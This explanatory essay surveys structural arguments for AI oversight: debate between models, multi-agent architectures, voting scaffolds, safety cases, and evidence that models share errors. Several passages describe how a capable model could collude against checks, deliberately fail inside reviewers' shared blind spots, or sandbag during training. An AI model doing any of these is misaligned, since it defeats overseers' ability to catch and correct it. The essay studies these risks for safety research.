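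Suppose each of the three reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time, so together they are far more reliable than any one of them. But suppose none of them can recognise 5% of harmful actions. Each reviewer may still miss 10% overall, but all three now miss the same action just over 5% of the time, about 50 times as often as before.

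Supporters of structural arguments think designers can keep failures separate even when the models are very capable. Sceptics reply that the safety of any arrangement depends on the properties of the models in it, which an upgrade can change even if the structure stays the same.

### Two debaters and a judge

One such argument concerns questions too hard for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Each agent gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying in it is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge can rely on the competition without having to trust either debater.

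In one of their examples, two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every possible destination, because a debater that knew of a better one, or of a fatal flaw in the other's choice, would win by naming it.

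A mathematical example shows how the method could let a judge check a claim too large to verify alone. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to a billion. The judge can't count them, but the debater must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which have to add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that.

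Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. A judge with limited time who checks one proposed answer can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge, watching a debate in which both sides play perfectly, can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly and no human judge is a fixed algorithm.

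Debate places no restrictions on the debaters, and one model can play both sides, so an upgrade strengthens the critic as much as the model it criticises. This is the best reason to think that debate could keep working as models improve. The theory had a gap, however, because the honest debater might have needed an exponentially long computation to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more.

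Irving and colleagues themselves worry that judges may believe whatever fits their existing opinions or fail to follow a technical argument, and that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies the opponent can't refute. They also warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

### Many systems with narrow tasks

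In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, budget and set of permitted effects, and sees no need for one agent that does everything. A service can still know a great deal. A translation system, for example, benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and sport, but it only translates text.

In a later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler applies this to large projects. Competing models propose plans, and people choose one with advice from competing critics. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small stages while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Human organisations separate roles in a similar way, for example by having different people spend the money and audit the accounts.

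The usual objection is that very capable systems would collude against the purpose of the structure. If they could all do better by working together than by exposing each other, they might find a way to do so, perhaps one their designers never thought of. Drexler answers that collusion depends on conditions, many of which designers control. The table lists these conditions as they appear in the restatement.

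| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Narrow, fixed channels |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that few can observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

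The conditions on the right are often good engineering practice even apart from safety. A developer who wants good answers will ask several different models, have others look for mistakes, and give each only the information it needs. Drexler concludes that adding untrusted components can make a system safer.

That conclusion depends on the components being different. Suppose a plan needs every component to go along with it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If the components are independent, the plan succeeds 73% of the time with three of them and only 12% with 20. But 20 copies of one model in the same situation might all make the same choice, even without exchanging messages, and the plan's chance of success would then stay close to 90%.

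Debate does badly on several of Drexler's conditions. It has just two participants, which can be copies of the same model, and each sees everything the other says. Only their opposed rewards keep them from colluding, so debate's safety depends heavily on whether training makes them oppose each other.

Drexler has a strong case against the claim that capable systems must always collude, because a single workable arrangement would refute it. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that the case for robust collusion relies on many unstated assumptions. A developer has the harder task of showing that a particular system meets the conditions and that they are sufficient for the models inside it.

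### A million small steps

Breaking work into tiny pieces limits each model even more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had failed beyond five or six discs.

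The system makes a new set of model calls for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

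If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a system without voting has essentially no chance of getting a million steps right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and their system made every move correctly.

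They argue that the same design could make AI safer. A model that sees only one small step has little influence and is easy to isolate and audit. Running several agents separately on each step gives them less opportunity to collude. And if small models can do most of the work, developers can avoid the risks of more powerful ones.

The last of these points is about the models, not the structure, and it would no longer apply if someone put a stronger model into the same system. The experiment also suited the method unusually well, because every step had one correct answer and the researchers supplied the whole strategy in advance. On most real projects, a person or model has to work out how to divide the task, which requires a wide view of it. An agent with a narrow view can do less damage, but it is also less able to notice that the plan as a whole is harmful. Meyerson and colleagues have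 begun to test a version in which agents also propose and vote on how to split a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

### Faults that are not accidents

Meyerson and colleagues compare their voting to the error correction that keeps computer memory and communications reliable. Those methods work partly because random faults are no more likely to occur where they do the most damage than anywhere else, but a sufficiently capable model could choose where to fail.

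In the earlier example, the three reviewers together missed about 5% of harmful actions. That figure applies when the harmful actions are accidental mistakes, spread at random over everything the reviewers might see. If a model deliberately kept its harmful actions within the reviewers' shared blind spot, they would miss every one, even though each reviewer missed only 10% in testing.

Voting has the same weakness, because it reinforces any mistake that most samples share. If the model gave the right move only 10% of the time at one step, voting until one move led by three would select the right move about once in 730 attempts. A test on 10,000 random steps, the number that Meyerson and colleagues used, would have only about a 1% chance of including that step.

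The experiment showed no sign of deliberate failure. In two runs of the test steps, no step went wrong both times, but the errors were not fully independent. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and a few others had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. When the scaffold repaired badly formatted responses instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected if errors were independent.

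A defender of the structure can reply that a model needs a motive to fail deliberately as well as the ability, and that most models may never have that motive. This may well be true, but it is a claim about the models' aims, and the structural argument was attractive because it would hold without such a claim.

### Safety cases and when they expire

Engineers in several industries have to make such assumptions explicit in a safety case. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They divide the arguments about AI into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company vouches for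 its safety (deference). They expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI becomes more powerful.

To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, testers list ways it might do so and design harmless tasks that require the same skills. They then show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on examples of how to do them. Clymer and colleagues consider this potentially strong evidence but rate its scalability as weak. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

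An argument from inability can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. Clymer and colleagues note that new scaffolds have greatly increased what models can do, and that testers are unlikely to find the best one. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in its two harnesses shows how much a test can underestimate a model. Developers can allow for this by showing that the model is far from having the dangerous ability. They can also monitor progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only if they have kept its weights secure. If the gains from scaffolds persist or grow, arguments from inability will go out of date sooner.

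Clymer and colleagues therefore want each approval to cover a limited period, with a new assessment before any extension, and want auditors to revoke it if new evidence undermines the safety case. They also recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", because a safety case's writers can overlook a danger and its reviewers may not notice the omission. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases because researchers have mostly written them to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

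Clymer and colleagues also consider how to add up the risk from many parts. If each of n subsystems had an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 subsystems with a risk of 0.01% each, that is 9.5%. They reject this formula partly because developers can respond to failed attempts. If developers shut everything down as soon as they catch one attempt, what matters is whether an attempt succeeds before they catch one. When attempts are independent, the probability of that is

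P(success) / (P(success) + P(caught)).

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, developers catch 20% of attempts, and attempts continue until one or the other happens, the chance that one succeeds before developers catch one is about 4.8%. Attempts may not be independent, because a system could learn from failures that nobody noticed. Harm that arises from interactions between subsystems needs a separate estimate, and tests designed for one system become impractical for thousands.

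### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, write out the premises of one argument in detail. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends back a report, after which the data centre is reset. The company trains the system through debate and continues to train it while it is in use. The safety case makes four claims:

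1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during use.
4. In this setting, that many bad answers can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the first claim, the company would need evidence that the model did not deliberately leave winning arguments untried during training. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get this evidence, though they suggest several lines of research. The second claim requires human judgements to be reliable enough. It also fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw would take too much computation for either side to find. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on a newer form of debate designed to make such arguments lose. This form works only if small changes in the estimated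 probabilities don't change the answer much. Otherwise it gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The fourth claim is the most structural. If one decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, and the company makes k decisions before it retrains the model, the potential damage before a correction depends on ρ × k. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions is at most proportional to ρ × k × √T, so making four times as many decisions only doubles the limit. This works for research advice, where a few bad answers waste time, but not where a single decision could be catastrophic, because ρ is then too large.

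Buhl and colleagues argue mainly from training and structure, but even their claim depends partly on a limit to the model's ability. They assume that the system is not "extremely" superhuman and that the data centre is secure. They say that nobody can currently make a strong case of this kind, but they expect better techniques to improve it. They also suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, so that safety would not depend on one imperfect argument.

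### What the arguments assume

A designer can fix some premises in advance. Code can restrict which components exchange messages, and a scaffold can give each model only one step of a task, whichever model it calls. Other premises concern how the models behave, and developers have to retest them after every upgrade. Even a sound checker, which never accepts anything that fails its test, can leave a specification gap between what it tests and what people want.

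| Premise | Where it matters | What a more capable model might change |
|---|---|---|
| The parts fail independently | Votes among copies, several reviewers | It makes fewer accidental mistakes, but models may share more of those that remain, and deliberate failures need not be random. |
| The judge is good enough to tell who is right | Debate, human choice among plans | Its arguments may become too hard for the judge to follow, although a better critic may also explain flaws more clearly. |
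| The parts don't game the check or cooperate against it | Debate, critics, monitors, votes | It may get better at earning approval without doing what people want, and at predicting how other parts will act. Better training might instead make it more honest. |
| The checker is sound and has the right specification | Proof checkers, test suites, rules in code | A sound checker stays sound, but the model may find more answers that pass the test and miss its purpose. It may also help people write better specifications. |

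## Whether the parts fail independently

In the earlier example, three reviewers with a shared blind spot were about 50 times as likely to all miss a harmful action as three independent ones. The same calculation shows that even a small overlap in what the checkers miss matters. In the table, every checker misses 10% of faults overall.

| Faults that no checker can detect | Missed by all of three checkers | Missed by all of ten |
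|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5% |

When three checkers each miss 10% of faults, a shared blind spot covering one fault in 1,000 roughly doubles the rate at which all three miss a fault, compared with independent failures. If the blind spot covers one fault in 20, adding seven more checkers that share it helps very little. Testing the checkers one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because each checker misses 10% of faults in both.

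Testing checkers in pairs can also miss shared failures. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of faults and each pair misses 1% together, as independence predicts. All three could still miss that same 1%, which is ten times the predicted 0.1%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a general version of this example. It also proves that if a scaffold picks one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to one model, its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one of the models answers correctly.

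### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the programs fail independently. The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

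Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more inputs. Six never failed on those inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs with multiple failures.

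Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

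Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, objected, as did several of his former students. They called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, which followed a stricter process, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, can still cause failures on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later analysed 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

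That counters the objection that the result came from careless students, though nobody had shown whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures. Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 18, and they did not conclude that voting was useless. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the factor would have been over 600.

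Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages to write 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

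Using a different company's agent helped only a little. When two programs from different harnesses each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%). For two programs from the same harness, the figure was 34 of 52 (65%).

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the single programs averaged 173. Voting was good at overruling that program but much less effective against the common mistake, because two programs that made it could outvote a correct one. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three.

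### Whether better models share more mistakes

Comparing the errors of language models is harder than it looks. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on many questions, simply because both usually give the right answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

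(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models have accuracies a and b on questions with n options, their chance agreement is about

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those on which both pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models agree on 85% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65.3% and CAPA is 0.57. At 90% accuracy, chance agreement rises to 81.3% and CAPA falls to 0.20. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

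Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

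The 0.84 correlation overstates the favouritism, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, which is still enough to matter when a scaffold's checker resembles its solver.

They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the correction for chance. If this trend continues, a second model will become a less independent check with each generation.

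Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion from different data and a simpler measure: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only two points higher when both came from the same company. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the increases were about five points for accuracy and seven for a shared company.

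One possible explanation is that strong models make most of their remaining mistakes on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Neither study's estimate of chance agreement accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. The cause matters little when a scaffold relies on several models to catch a fault and they all miss it.

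Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, criticise CAPA for counting agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Their own measure counts only shared wrong answers and adjusts for tempting options by checking how often other models choose them. They still found more shared failure than expected by chance across 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. This supports the finding that current models share mistakes, but their main analysis holds ability constant, so it doesn't test whether better models share more. The evidence that they do comes mainly from models released by early 2025.

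*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also finds that models' errors overlap strongly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since each weaker model's vote counted as much as the best model's.

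*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But some of this correlation would exist even between flawless forecasters, because an event that surprises everyone produces errors in all their forecasts.

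*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average answer to each question. But those averages were wrong, and different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. If the fifteen models' biases had been independent, averaging their answers would have reduced the bias almost fourfold. On the first set of questions, averaging didn't reduce it at all. Removing the suspicious 5.5% of questions changed the average error by only about 5%, so incorrect answer keys weren't the main cause.

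### Unanimous and wrong

Models can also become less independent while they work. If five agents answer separately and disagree, the scaffold can treat the disagreement as a sign that something may be wrong. If the agents talk first, they may settle on one answer, which removes that sign.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 multiple-choice questions. Five independent samples all gave the same wrong answer on six questions (2.4%), while five agents that debated did so on 41 (16.4%). The debaters' final answer was wrong on 43.3% of the questions, so about 38% of their errors were unanimous.

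The puzzles with split evidence, described earlier, suggest how this happens. When all four of an agent's peers supported the same wrong answer as the agent, it abandoned that answer only 4.4% of the time. When the agent received messages from unrelated puzzles, it abandoned the answer 63.0% of the time. Those messages gave the agent no relevant reason to change its mind, so the real discussion was probably keeping agents from abandoning their initial wrong answers.

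This result comes from one small model, and stronger ones may resist their peers better. Even so, a scaffold that treats unanimity as approval should record each agent's answer before the agents talk. They can discuss the problem afterwards, but the scaffold shouldn't count their later agreement as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Mixing different models

The usual reply is to use different models. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, where they report that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. They tested voting and debate on seven benchmarks, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

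They explain the result in terms of effective channels, meaning sources of evidence that don't repeat each other. If each new channel uncovers a share α of the evidence still missing, then K channels leave at most

(1 − α)^K

of the original uncertainty about the answer. With α = 0.5, two channels leave at most 25% and four leave about 6%. Sixteen agents that all reason in the same way count as one channel and leave up to 50%. What matters is therefore how many different ways of reasoning the team has, which may be far fewer than its number of agents.

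The size of the benefit depends on how the agents differ. When Yang, Qu and colleagues kept the same pool of models and varied only the personas in the prompts, voting on grade-school maths improved by 0.8 to 4.0 points. Two agents with different personas scored 87.3%, below the 89.7% scored by 16 agents with the same persona. In a separate comparison, a mixture of the three models did better than the average of each used alone. A developer would also want to know whether the mixture beat the best single model, which the vote on Colombian law did not do.

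Higher accuracy also doesn't show that failures have become independent. A mixed team can gain because one model can answer questions that another can't, even if all of them still fail on the same remaining questions. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama and Qwen models, their errors became less correlated but the vote hardly improved. Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families helps, but a structural safety argument requires a figure for how often every checker fails at once.

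Models from different companies may also be more alike than they appear. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three likely reasons: overlapping training data, similar alignment methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Distillation can pass on mistakes as well as skills, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has happened. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

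Most of the overlap in errors would remain even without the known links between models. On the larger leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting the result, and still found that errors converged. Such comparisons can't rule out that two developers trained on outputs from the same third model, and none of these studies measures how much each cause contributes.

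Even models with nothing in common in their training would make some of the same mistakes. The students of 1986 didn't learn from each other's programs, but they still made the same mistakes, possibly because some parts of the problem were harder than others. All the agents in a scaffold may also read the same ambiguous specification or misleading document. Using different models can't fix that, though giving the agents separate sources of information might.

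Developers can at least choose models by how they behave instead of by who made them. Tieman and Markou measured how similar pairs of models were by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when combined. After correction for chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many failures as the most similar pairs. How much the answers differed in meaning had almost no bearing on how many failures a pair shared. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to verifiers that tended to fail together or to share failures with the model they were checking. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote, though the weights also favoured more accurate verifiers, which may explain part of the gain.

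These methods reduce shared failures but don't eliminate them, so a developer can't just multiply the checkers' separate miss rates. The developer has to measure how often all the checkers fail together, which takes far more testing. If a safety case allows at most one fault in 1,000 to get past all three checkers, testers need to try about 3,000 representative faults, and have none get past all three, to be 95% confident that the limit is met. For a limit of one in a million, they need about three million. Better models make this harder because they leave fewer errors to study. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measures shared errors among AI judges, warns that its estimates for frontier models rest on fewer mistakes.

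## Whether a weaker judge can oversee a stronger model through debate

Testers can measure how often several checkers fail together only by using faults they already know about. But developers also want to oversee models on questions where nobody they trust knows the answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such questions, on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have since tested it with people and weaker models as judges.

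### The first experiments

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges, and more so when the debaters were more persuasive. But the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the debaters passing on evidence rather than exposing lies. Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

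Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because in many of these experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge often didn't hear the case for the right one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. If the judge gives an honest model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest model's answer 0.6, honesty has an advantage of log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In a small test on 100 school maths questions, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method tested. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide without hearing any argument.

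### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the models on both sides become more capable. They had up to 14 models play four games and gave each model two Elo ratings, one as the overseer and one as the overseen. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the overseer's chance of winning is

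1 / (1 + 10^((overseen − overseer) / 400)).

An overseer wins half its games when the ratings are equal and one in 11 when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The last column below gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

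| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
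| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate had the highest success rate at a 400-point gap, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate was therefore barely better than guessing. Its rate at that gap is an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points.

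The trend in the ratings is more encouraging. On three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at beating the judge as debaters. On the fourth, neither rating changed much. Each set had only 20 questions. The debate design should keep debaters' ratings fairly flat, since a stronger model argues more skilfully for both the truth and the lie. That protection depends on the two debaters really opposing each other, which Engels and colleagues assume.

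### Nested oversight

If one model can't oversee a far stronger one, a chain of models might. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances of success at each step.

Engels and colleagues' formula shows when a chain of oversight steps helps. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and neither role has an advantage between equals. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time across a gap of 400 points. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, but both succeed less than 6% of the time, so the chain is less likely to work than the single step.

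Now suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that the whole gap is 800 points. A single step again succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into four 200-point steps raises the success rate, but only to 33%, because each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four must succeed. Adding more steps lowers the overall rate.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that each model that passes is as trustworthy as the first overseer. If one overseer misses a hidden flaw, the flawed model becomes the next overseer, and the later steps may be worthless. Engels and colleagues also told the models to misbehave instead of testing models that misbehaved without being told to.

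### Two studies from 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge recognise wrong solutions. A stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, chooses whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then rules on whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the judge sees only the proposer's arguments for the answer it chose. This baseline is fairer than one that makes a consultant defend an answer it knows is wrong.

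The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The metric, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
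| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

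For debate to help, according to Elasky and colleagues, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's points for itself. In the pairings where debate helped, reviewers found that judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, the figure was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the participants had told it. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more.

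In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as one in the history of supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. Judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterward. The table shows results for AI judges that were not told what to believe, and for human judges recruited so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic.

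| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The experiment involved 507 people, but the percentages for this debate condition correspond to just 92 of them, with 38 right answers before debate and 53 after. Their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and may be no better than chance. When several people's answers were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after.

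The title overstates the results. GPT-5.2 improved, and two other models did too when their prompts gave them a belief about the topic that was true in half of the cases: GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Without such prompts, the five larger AI judges were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate. They had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to gain from the debate.

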